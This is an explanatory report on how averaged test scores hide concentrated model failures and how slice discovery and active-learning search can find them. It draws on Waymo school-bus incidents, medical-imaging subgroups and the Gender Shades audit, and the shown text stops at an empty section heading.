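# Finding Where a Learned Model Fails by Searching Plausible Inputs It Has Not Been Tested On

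## What a local vulnerability is and how an average hides it

A local vulnerability is a set of related, realistic inputs on which a machine-learning model fails far more often than its overall score suggests. Developers usually judge a model by its average error on a test set, which is a collection of inputs with known answers that they kept out of training. That average is a fair summary when errors are spread fairly evenly over the inputs. But if the errors are concentrated in a small group of related inputs, the model can have a low average error and still fail on nearly every input in that group.

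In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models as agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) and argued that one metric is not enough to understand how they behave. They used twelve metrics instead, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This report covers a narrower problem, which is how a tester can find where errors occur among the possible inputs without running millions of tests. Many of the methods are forms of active learning, which uses the results so far to choose the next test.

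### A running example: robotaxis and school buses

By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents in which self-driving taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo illegally passed school buses (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025.

At least one of the scenes was ordinary. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on an incident of 12 January. At 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather and on a dry road, the car came to a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and stopped. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove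 past.

The tested model is whatever produces the behaviour under test, here the driving software together with the remote assistant. An input is one traffic scene, and an error occurs when the car passes a bus but should have waited. A *query* is one test of the model on one chosen input. It includes the work of staging the scene with a real bus or running it in a simulator, then checking whether the car did the right thing. The *query budget* is the number of queries that a search may make. The *tolerance* is the highest error that the tester will accept, and a *failure region* is a set of related inputs on which the error exceeds the tolerance. A failure region is a *local vulnerability* if the model's average error is still acceptable.

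*Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning* (Lämmle, Bogoclu and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition of local validity for models that predict a number. A model is locally valid at input x if |δ(x)| ≤ ξ, where δ(x) is the model's prediction at x minus the true value and ξ is the tolerance. It is globally valid if this holds at every x in the domain. Being valid on average is a much weaker property. The paper's example is a model whose error stays within the tolerance for 80% of inputs but exceeds it over whole stretches of the rest. A model with a poor average can also be usable in part of its domain. For a yes-or-no outcome such as passing a bus, the error is the fraction of scenes in the region that end in failure.

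It is hard to tell whether the Austin buses meet this definition. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports a statement from Waymo's safety chief that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States, and that none of the Austin events involved a collision. Some two dozen known violations in Austin is a low rate against thousands of encounters a week, so the error may be small if the region is "all encounters with school buses". A tighter region, such as buses with their stop arms out on certain kinds of street, would have a higher rate, but nobody has published the counts needed to compute it. The answer also depends on the tolerance, which is presumably far lower for driving past children as they board than for a clumsy lane change.

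### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scenes with a stopped school bus make up 0.2% of everything a car meets, that the car gets 90% of them wrong, and that it gets 3% of all other scenes wrong. The average error is a sum over regions:

average error = Σ (share of inputs in the region) × (error rate in the region)

| Region | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to average | Expected cases in 10,000 tests | Expected errors |
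|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18 points | 20 | 18 |
| Everything else | 99.8% | 3% | 2.99 points | 9,980 | 299 |
| All inputs | 100% | 3.17% | 3.17 points | 10,000 | 317 |

A tester who accepts error rates up to 5% would pass this car. If it handled buses as well as it handles everything else, its average error rate would be 3.00% instead of 3.17%. The bus failures therefore add only about 0.17 points to the average, which is no more than chance could add, since the standard error of a 3.17% error rate on 10,000 cases is roughly 0.18 points.

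In this version the results at least include the 18 failures, but they are mixed in with about 299 other errors. Unless somebody sorts the results by kind of scene (into *slices*, subsets of data that share a describable feature), nothing shows that the 18 belong together.

The problem is worse when the data contain no case from the region, because the average then carries no information about it. The measured error is about 3% whether the car fails at none of the buses or at all of them. Luck alone would almost never leave such a gap in 10,000 random scenes, where the chance of drawing no bus is about two in a billion. In 500 random scenes, that chance is 37%.

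The more worrying cause is the way people collect data. Test drives that all took place during the July holidays would probably include no child boarding a school bus, however many miles the cars covered. Developers also often split one collection into a training set and a test set. Any case missing from the collection is then missing from both sets, so testing won't show whether the model can handle a case it never had a chance to learn.

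### What random testing costs

Let p be the *failure probability*, the chance of a failure when inputs come from a stated distribution, such as everything the car meets in a year. If n random tests are drawn independently from that distribution, the chance that none of them finds a failure is (1 − p)^n. A developer who runs 10,000 tests on a model that fails on average once in 10,000 uses therefore has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

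The chance of a miss falls to 5% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. If p = 1/10,000, it takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Medical statisticians use the same equation in the other direction. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, consider a small trial in which none of n patients has a given side effect. At confidence 1 − α, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − α^(1/n). Their example is hearing loss from the cancer drug cisplatin, which affects up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. Seven patients without hearing loss are enough to conclude, with 90% confidence, that an added therapy has brought the rate below 31%, but little else. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is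 harmless because no side effects appeared in limited data.

Confirming that a failure is very rare can take an impractical amount of testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, the company would need to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, it would need 300 million miles for 95% confidence. After a substantial change to the software, the earlier results might no longer apply.

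The number of uses matters as much as the number of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but it will appear about a thousand times in a billion uses.

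All of this assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. If they don't, as with the July test drives, no number of passed tests bounds the failure rate in September.

### Valid, likely and unobserved inputs

Three properties of an input are easy to confuse. An input is *valid*, or *plausible*, if it satisfies a stated rule for what could really occur. It is *likely* if it occurs often in use. It is *unobserved* if neither the training data nor the test data contain it. A stopped school bus is valid but not very likely, since it appears in only 0.2% of scenes. It may also be unobserved if the test drives took place in summer, when schools are closed. Yet on a street with a school at eight in the morning, it is one of the most likely things a car will meet. A bus hovering a metre above the road is also unobserved, but it is not valid, so testers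 should not use a query on it.

In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) test world models, which predict what an environment will do next after a given action. They count an input as valid if a tester can set it up through the environment's ordinary controls and it passes checks fixed in advance. They add that "validity does not imply prevalence" and decline to estimate how often the failures they found would happen in use. They are right to decline, because a search over valid inputs can establish that a failure exists, but estimating its probability requires a distribution over inputs, which is often unavailable for rare cases. A validity rule is simple to enforce when a simulator has a fixed list of settings, but much harder to enforce for generated pictures or text.

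For testing, an input counts as "unobserved" when the data contain no example similar enough for a result on that example to be evidence about the input. Taken literally, the word would cover almost every new photograph, because no two match pixel for pixel.

### Single errors and adversarial examples

*ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models, distinguishes between a failure case, which is one test where the model's output is wrong, and a failure mode, which is a coherent group of related weaknesses. The distinction matters because single errors are common. The invented car makes about 299 of them per 10,000 scenes away from the buses, and fixing any one of them might achieve very little.

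A few more queries nearby can usually tell the two apart. If a car fails at a stopped bus, the tester can try three similar scenes, one on another street, one at another hour, and one with the bus facing the other way. At the background error rate of 3%, all three fail with a probability of about 0.003% if the errors are independent. Inside a region with a 90% error rate, they all fail 73% of the time. The main reason to search is that a tester who has a reason to look at buses can choose these three scenes directly, while random testing would need about 1,500 scenes to include three buses.

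*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a change too small to notice, computed to make a network misclassify it. For an image x, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, the network was still 51% accurate under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but its accuracy on the computed images was zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

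The bus appears on school mornings without an attacker having to compute it, and if the region is real, the scenes next to it fail too. A search for adversarial inputs and a search for plausible failures can look alike because both push towards higher error, but they cover different sets of inputs. Szegedy and colleagues kept the change small and otherwise required only that pixel values stay in their normal range, which is true of any picture. Uesato and colleagues restrict their search to the distribution of situations on which the agent trained.

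### What the evidence has to settle

The evidence is mixed on whether search beats random testing with the same number of queries. A typical search fits a statistical model to the results so far (a *surrogate*) and uses a scoring formula (an *acquisition rule*) to choose the next query, and both could mislead it. Shi and colleagues gave each method 64 queries on a grid of 12,016 valid inputs. Random search found a failure above their threshold in 10.9% of runs, and their own method did so in 54.7%. In *CADAQUES* (2026), a study of automated discovery under a budget, neither of the two strategies that concentrated their queries did significantly better than random search, which had the smallest median error of the three. The main problem was that a strategy could settle on a reading inflated by noise and keep searching around it. With ten runs per strategy, the comparison could easily have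 missed a moderate advantage, but it does show that an advantage can't be assumed.

The benefit of adaptive testing also depends on the number of trials. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of a customer-service agent on 70 airline scenarios and weighted each failure by its consequences. With 50 trials, the adaptive method recovered 86% of the weighted failures that perfect hindsight could have found, against 25% for spreading the trials evenly. With 700 trials, the figures were nearly 100% and 81%. The method divided trials among scenarios that somebody had already written, so the result doesn't show whether a search can find inputs that nobody thought of.

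A failure found by search may not be real, or may not extend to nearby inputs. A search reports the worst results out of many, so some will be bad luck, and some may come from a fault in the simulator or the answer key. A *held-out retest* checks the failure again with data or random seeds that the search did not use. Shi and colleagues do this, and separately test neighbouring valid inputs, because a failure can repeat perfectly at one input and not occur at those close to it.

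Finally, whether the failures matter in use depends on how often the inputs occur and how much harm a failure does, and a search for high error measures neither. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury give a failure 5 points if the scenario calls for an irreversible action and 1 point if it only involves looking something up. With 50 trials, a strategy that targeted high failure rates alone recovered 67% of the achievable total, and one that multiplied the failure rate by these points recovered 82%. The points are their judgement, and another airline might set them differently.

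Finding a region where a model fails also does not guarantee that it will be repaired. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over the school buses, and Blad reports that violations in Austin continued afterwards. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026) writes in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the question is whether the 2025 recall worked.

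## Evidence from existing data and systems in use

Real models show the same pattern as the hypothetical car that failed at 90% of stopped school buses but had an average error rate of 3.17%. Some of the clearest measurements come from medical imaging.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If the test set records only "lung cancer", a model can miss most tumours of one kind without anybody noticing.

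Their most worrying case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed a standard model's errors on a public collection of chest X-rays and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one.

The model's AUC was 0.87 for all cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain, which is of little use to a doctor because a patient with a drain is already being treated. It did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis because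 an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

A model for detecting hip fractures had a smaller gap. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures the radiologist classed as subtle. By these figures, the model missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical. Whether cervical fractures are a failure region depends on the tolerance. A hospital might accept a 9% miss rate for them, but it would at least want to know the rate.

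Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subgroups. An expert can list the subclasses in advance and label them all, but this finds only the subclasses the expert thought of. An auditor can read through the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may not recognise a pattern, especially a rare one. The third way is to let an algorithm cluster the cases and compare error rates between clusters. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. It mostly failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall, but the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference an analyst would probably have overlooked.

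The missing labels are still a problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which studies medical images with incomplete subgroup records, notes that the failures that matter to doctors do not always correspond to the information developers have.

### An audit of commercial face analysis

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. They ran the test in April and May 2017, so the error rates below don't describe what these companies sell now.

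| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors. Looking at sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the error rate for this group. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

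Photo quality could instead have explained the pattern, because the European pictures tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the South African pictures, which had similar resolution and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

The overall error rates depend heavily on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, 4.4% of the 500 people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If each group had kept the error rate in the table, IBM's overall error on a test set with that make-up would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's about 2% instead of 6.3%.

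Outsiders could do this audit because the companies let anyone pay to submit a photograph. Nobody outside Waymo can test its cars on a thousand school buses, which is one reason the Austin violations have no corresponding error rate.

### How slice discovery works

Buolamwini and Gebru already suspected that skin type and sex mattered. *Slice discovery* methods look for failing groups that nobody has named. Most of them work in three steps:

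1. Turn each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed by a neural network so that similar inputs get similar lists.
2. Group inputs that are close together and on which the model does badly.
3. Describe what the members of each group have in common, in words.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used embeddings from networks trained on pictures paired with text, so that a photograph of a snowy road and the phrase "snowy road" get similar numbers. Domino assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions. The weight of slice j for a given example is

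P(slice j) × P(embedding | slice j) × P(label | slice j)^γ × P(prediction | slice j)^γ

Domino adjusts the slices until the examples are as probable as possible in total. The parameter γ sets how much the model's errors count. At γ = 0 this is ordinary clustering by similarity, and a larger γ favours slices in which the model makes one kind of mistake, such as detecting a bird in an empty sky. To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

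D'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, objected to dividing up the whole dataset when only the bad parts are of interest. Their method moves a single soft-edged ball through the space of embeddings, looking for the place where the model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are) is highest. An example with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the ball and a larger τ makes it smaller. The search chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σkᵢ above a minimum size S. Without that minimum, the ball would shrink onto the single worst example. After each find, the method reduces the losses of the examples inside the ball and starts again, so that the next search goes elsewhere.

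*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding slices whose errors have the same cause in the training data. The *influence* of a training example on a test example is the estimated change in the model's loss on the test example if developers removed the training example and retrained the model. The method computes a short vector for every example, such that the dot product of a training example's vector and a test example's vector gives this influence. It then groups the test examples with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Two errors end up in the same group if the same training examples pushed the model towards them.

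The methods need different kinds of access. Domino needs only the model's predictions, so it can run on a commercial service. The Spotlight needs the model's last internal layer, and influence clustering needs the model's gradients and training data.

### How well the methods find known slices

To test a slice discovery method, researchers need data in which they already know where the model fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they made a subclass rare in the training data, tied the label to an irrelevant feature, or corrupted the labels of one subclass. Their method, Domino, found the planted slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But on photographs where the label was tied to an irrelevant feature, it did worse than a baseline that just sorts examples by true label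 and prediction. Domino also describes the slices it finds, and for photographs its top-ranked phrase was the name of the slice or a synonym in roughly 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

D'Eon and colleagues took 3,000 images in ten broad classes, gave random labels to all 50 images of one subclass (all the Chihuahuas, say) and checked whether the Spotlight could pick out those 50. Over 600 runs, it typically reached an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines the share of the selected images that belong to the subclass with the share of the subclass that the method selected, and 1 is perfect. They also ran it on a sentiment model and 20,000 Amazon reviews. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a four- or five-star rating. The first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently classified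 as negative. Grouping matters here because a list of the worst single errors would have shown the tester mostly labelling mistakes.

Wang and colleagues ran influence clustering on Eyuboglu's cases, where it beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and failure type. They then compared five methods on a synthetic benchmark of simple shapes. Influence clustering found 91% of the planted failures, the Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. But 15% of the failures that influence clustering reported were false, compared with 9% for the Spotlight and 7% for Domino.

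These rankings are somewhat doubtful because each method does well in its inventors' own tests. D'Eon and colleagues dispute Domino's win over the Spotlight and suspect that Eyuboglu's team ran the Spotlight with poor settings. The usual score is also generous, as described in *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a newer method that groups errors by human-readable concepts. For each planted slice, the evaluator takes the discovered slice that matches it best and counts how many of that slice's ten most typical members belong to the planted one. A tester with real data has no planted slice to compare against, so cannot tell which discovered slice is the good one. Checking ten typical members also reveals little about how much of the failing group the method captured, so *CB-SLICE* adds a second measure for that.

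The choice of embedding seems to matter about as much as the clustering. On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues lost nearly 15 percentage points of precision when they took embeddings from the tested model's own internal layer instead of an outside network. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that shouldn't affect the answer, such as how a scanner was set up. If those differences cause errors anyway, the failing images may not be close together in the network's own embedding, and clustering there will miss them.

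### Whether a discovered slice is a failure region

Low accuracy inside a discovered slice is limited as evidence, because the methods use the model's errors to define the slice. Wang and colleagues applied their method to 7,600 news stories that a model had sorted into four topics with 475 errors. It returned nine bad slices containing 452 stories in total, on which the model's accuracy was 3%. Those slices therefore hold about 438 of the 475 errors and only about 14 correct answers, which makes them close to a list of the model's mistakes sorted by type.

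One of the nine contained 45 business stories, all of which the model had labelled "world". Wang and colleagues suggest that mentions of countries misled it. They may be right, but business stories that mention a country and that the model got right would tend to land in a different slice, since their predictions differ. So the 0% accuracy is not the model's accuracy on business stories that mention a country. To measure that, somebody has to collect such stories without looking at the model's answers. For testing purposes, a failure region must be a set of inputs that a tester can recognise before knowing whether the model fails on them. (Another of the slices, with 139 stories, looked like a labelling mistake, as the "science" stories in it were about technology companies and the model had called them "business".)

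Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran this check with people. They showed 15 participants 40 slices that Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, had found for a model that detects objects in everyday photographs, along with random samples of the model's errors for comparison. For each set of photographs, the participant described a group on which the model might do badly, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then found up to 40 photographs matching each description, whether or not the model had got them right, and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy for that type of object in general. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap exceeded a set threshold.

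Participants were more often correct with slices from the two algorithms than with random errors, so the tools do help. But Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how coherent a slice looked, measured by how many of the 20 photographs shown fitted a participant's description, and whether that description was correct. A model might handle most snowy streets well, for example, even if 18 of the 20 errors shown are of a snowy street. Participants also often described the same slice differently. The study had only 15 participants and tested one type of model, so it can't show how often engineers would go wrong with their own systems. It does weaken earlier evaluations that counted a slice as a success because somebody could describe it.

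Some later methods start from a describable feature. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind the errors, then uses similarity scores instead of hand labeling to mark which examples have each attribute. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) treats each candidate slice as a hypothesis and tests it statistically. Starting from the feature is the right order, because a feature that doesn't refer to the model's errors picks out successes as well as failures.

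### Slices that look bad by chance

Even a slice defined from the inputs alone can mislead if it is one of many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an error rate of 3% on every kind of input and that a tester divides 10,000 test cases into 500 slices of 20. A slice has 0.6 errors on average, but the probability that it has three or more is about 2.1%, so around ten of the 500 slices will have an error rate of 15% or higher. The chance that at least one slice reaches 20% is about 74%. A report listing the ten worst slices would look alarming, even though their high error rates would be due to chance.

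An analyst can easily reach 500 slices without noticing. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether there is a cyclist, give 40 slices defined by one feature, 760 by two and 9,120 by three. Smaller slices add to the problem because a few unlucky cases shift their error rates more. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues partly guarded against this by ignoring clusters of 100 cases or fewer.

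One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each slice. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of slices. Keeping the overall chance at 5% with 500 slices means allowing each slice a 0.01% chance, which here requires at least 6 errors in 20 cases. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses real problems. A slice with a true error rate of 20% would reach 6 errors only about a fifth of the time. The correction also requires a count of the slices the tester considered, which is hard to give for an algorithm that adjusts slice boundaries until it finds errors.

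A better remedy is to retest the worst slices on held-out data. A slice that looked bad by chance will fall back to about 3 errors in 100 fresh cases, while one with a true error rate of 20% will show about 20. Since the tester retests only a few slices, the correction for multiple comparisons is small. But small slices, which most need checking, may not have 100 fresh cases.

### Searching an unlabelled pool for confident errors

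All of these methods need data that is already labelled. Often a tester has a large pool of inputs but can check the model's answers on only a few of them. Each check is a query, and the tester has to choose which inputs to query.

Testers commonly check the inputs on which a model is least confident, but this misses *unknown unknowns*, the inputs on which a model is confident and wrong. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) built on a search method by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which grouped the pool of inputs into clusters and learned which clusters contained the most errors of this kind. That method gave one point for each error found, so it was rewarded for continuing to search where it had already found errors. When Bansal and Weld applied it to a model that confuses cats with dogs, most of the first five errors it returned were similar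 photographs of tabby cats near a cage, and a tester would learn very little from each additional one.

Bansal and Weld instead reward a set of queries for how much of the pool its errors help to explain:

U = Σₓ c(x) × max over errors q found so far of sim(x, q)

Here c(x) is the model's confidence on input x, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and q, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get farther apart. Each input in the pool counts once, based on its similarity to the nearest known error.

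Suppose the pool contains ten cats that the model calls dogs with full confidence, six near a cage and four on a sofa. The similarity is 0.9 between cats in the same group and 0.1 between cats in different groups. Finding one caged cat adds 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.9. A second caged cat adds only 0.1, because the first already covered it at 0.9. A sofa cat adds 0.9 for itself and 0.8 for each of the other three, or 3.3 in total. Counting errors would give the second caged cat and the sofa cat the same value.

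The utility has *diminishing returns*, which means that a new error never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set within it. Finding the best set of B inputs is computationally intractable, but because of diminishing returns, a greedy strategy that always takes the input that adds most achieves at least 63% of the best possible utility. The proof tracks the gap between the greedy total so far and the best achievable total. At any step, adding all B inputs of the best set would close this gap. By diminishing returns, the amounts those inputs would each add on their own sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close 1/B of it or more. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After B steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

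This guarantee assumes the tester already knows which inputs are errors, which would make the search unnecessary. Because a real search has to guess, Bansal and Weld's practical version multiplies the coverage an input would add by the estimated probability that it is an error. After each query, it updates that estimate for the input's whole cluster. They say this version has no worst-case bound, since the model may turn out to be correct on any queried input, which then adds no coverage.

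Bansal and Weld tested it on three text datasets and the cat and dog photographs, after leaving something out of the training data (black cats, for example). The practical search achieved between 48% and 74% of the utility of the greedy search that knew all the errors, and between 24% and 46% more utility than Lakkaraju's method. The second comparison isn't very informative, because Lakkaraju's method was designed to count errors and they scored it on coverage. They also didn't test whether people understand a model better after seeing the more varied errors, although that was the purpose.

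The coverage utility has another weakness for finding local vulnerabilities. It sums over the pool, so it gives more weight to common kinds of input. Bansal and Weld intended this, and it makes sense if the pool resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. But if only two scenes in a pool of 5,000 show a stopped school bus, finding that the model fails on both adds little more than 2 to the total, while finding one error in a group of 200 similar scenes could add nearly 200. The search will tend to test the bus scenes late, and a small budget may run out before then.

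### Inputs that nobody collected

Even with better clustering, the searches above can only return examples that are already in the data. Wang and colleagues call this a major limitation of their method, since the data must include the kind of error the tester is looking for. D'Eon and colleagues make the related point that the Spotlight can reveal a systematic error but cannot prove that a model has none.

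IJB-A included only 22 darker-skinned women (4.4% of its subjects), too few for a precise error rate, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected new photographs. They could do this because they knew which group was underrepresented. Without such a suspicion, finding a failure depends on what the collection happens to contain. The Spotlight exposed the sentiment model's failure on Spanish because some Amazon customers wrote their reviews in Spanish. The same model may well fail on Polish, but no analysis of a collection without Polish reviews could show it.

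## How a search chooses its next input, and what theory guarantees

To find failures on inputs that nobody collected, a tester has to create those inputs and query the model on them. This is easiest when a few settings describe a scene. For a car approaching a stopped school bus, the settings might be the car's speed, the time of day, the rainfall and the distance at which the bus comes into view. Each combination of settings is a point in an *input space* with one dimension per setting. Because each query takes time or money, the tester has to choose which points to query.

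A graded error is more useful here than a plain pass or fail. Suppose the error f(x) in scene x is the distance in metres by which the car overruns the point where it should have stopped (negative if it stops early), and the tolerance ξ is 1 metre. An overrun of 0.9 metres is a pass, but it suggests that the car would fail in a slightly harder scene. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, made a similar choice when they searched for settings of a cosmological model that fit measurements of radiation from the early universe. They modelled how badly each setting fit the data instead of its confidence level, which was zero for most settings, whether the fit was poor or terrible.

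### The loop

Most active-learning methods repeat the same cycle. Lämmle and colleagues use this version to find where a model is locally valid:

1. Query a few inputs spread over the whole space. They use ten per dimension, placed by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and puts one input in each interval.
2. Fit a surrogate to all the results so far.
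3. Draw a large number of candidate inputs at random (5,000 per dimension, up to 50,000) and score each one with the acquisition rule.
4. Query the candidate with the highest score and add the result to the data.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the query budget has run out or the surrogate's estimated chance of misclassifying a candidate, averaged over all candidates, has fallen below a limit set in advance.

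Step 3 uses no queries, because scoring a candidate requires only the surrogate. The loop is therefore useful when running a query takes much longer than choosing it. Bryan and colleagues needed about 20 seconds to choose among 2,000 candidates and three minutes to simulate the one they chose. If a simulation had taken a millisecond, they could have run 20,000 random ones in the time it took to choose.

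The rule for what counts as a plausible input also applies in step 3, since a search can only return inputs that are among its candidates. If every candidate has clear weather, the search will never find a failure in rain. Bryan and colleagues drew their candidates at random from the continuous space because a fixed grid can miss a region between its points.

The second stopping condition in step 5 depends on the surrogate's own estimate, so a wrongly confident surrogate can end the search too early.

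### What a Gaussian process predicts

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted error and a standard deviation for every input, including those that nobody has queried. It treats the errors at all inputs as random quantities and assumes that any finite group of them has a joint normal distribution. In the simplest version, every predicted error is zero before the first query. After n queries, the prediction at an input x is, in the form given by Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*,

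μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ

The symbols mean the following:

- μ(x) is the predicted error at x, and σ(x) is its standard deviation.
- y is the column of n measured errors.
- k(a, b) is the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the errors at inputs a and b vary together.
- kₓ is the column of kernel values between x and each of the n queried inputs, and kₓᵀ is the same list written as a row.
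- K is the n × n table of kernel values between the queried inputs themselves.
- s² is the variance of the noise in one measurement, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- k(x, x) is the variance at x before any queries.

The predicted error at x is a weighted sum of the measured errors, in which inputs similar to x generally get more weight. The inverse matrix keeps near-identical queries from counting as separate pieces of evidence. The variance at x is its value before any queries, minus an amount that depends on how informative the queries are about x.

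A common kernel is the squared exponential, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ℓ²), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is the *length-scale*. Suppose only the distance at which the bus comes into view matters, ℓ is 10 metres and there is no noise. A tester queries a scene with a viewing distance of 40 metres, and the car overruns by 1.5 metres. At 45 metres the kernel value is 0.88, so the predicted overrun is 1.32 metres with a standard deviation of 0.47. At 70 metres the kernel value is 0.01, so the prediction is 0.02 metres with a standard deviation of nearly 1, almost the same as before the query.

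With a length-scale of 30 metres, the same single query would give a predicted overrun of 0.91 metres at 70 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed length-scale. Testers usually choose the length-scale that makes the observed results most probable. They often fit a separate one for each setting, so a setting with little effect on the error gets a long length-scale.

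This procedure can miss a local vulnerability. If the first 40 queries all show the car stopping correctly, the length-scale that fits them best will probably be long, since the results barely vary. The surrogate then gives small standard deviations between the queries, even though a narrow failure region could lie there. The formula for σ²(x) also does not contain y, so a surprising result has the same effect on the uncertainty as an expected one unless the tester refits the kernel afterwards.

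### Searching for the worst error or for the boundary

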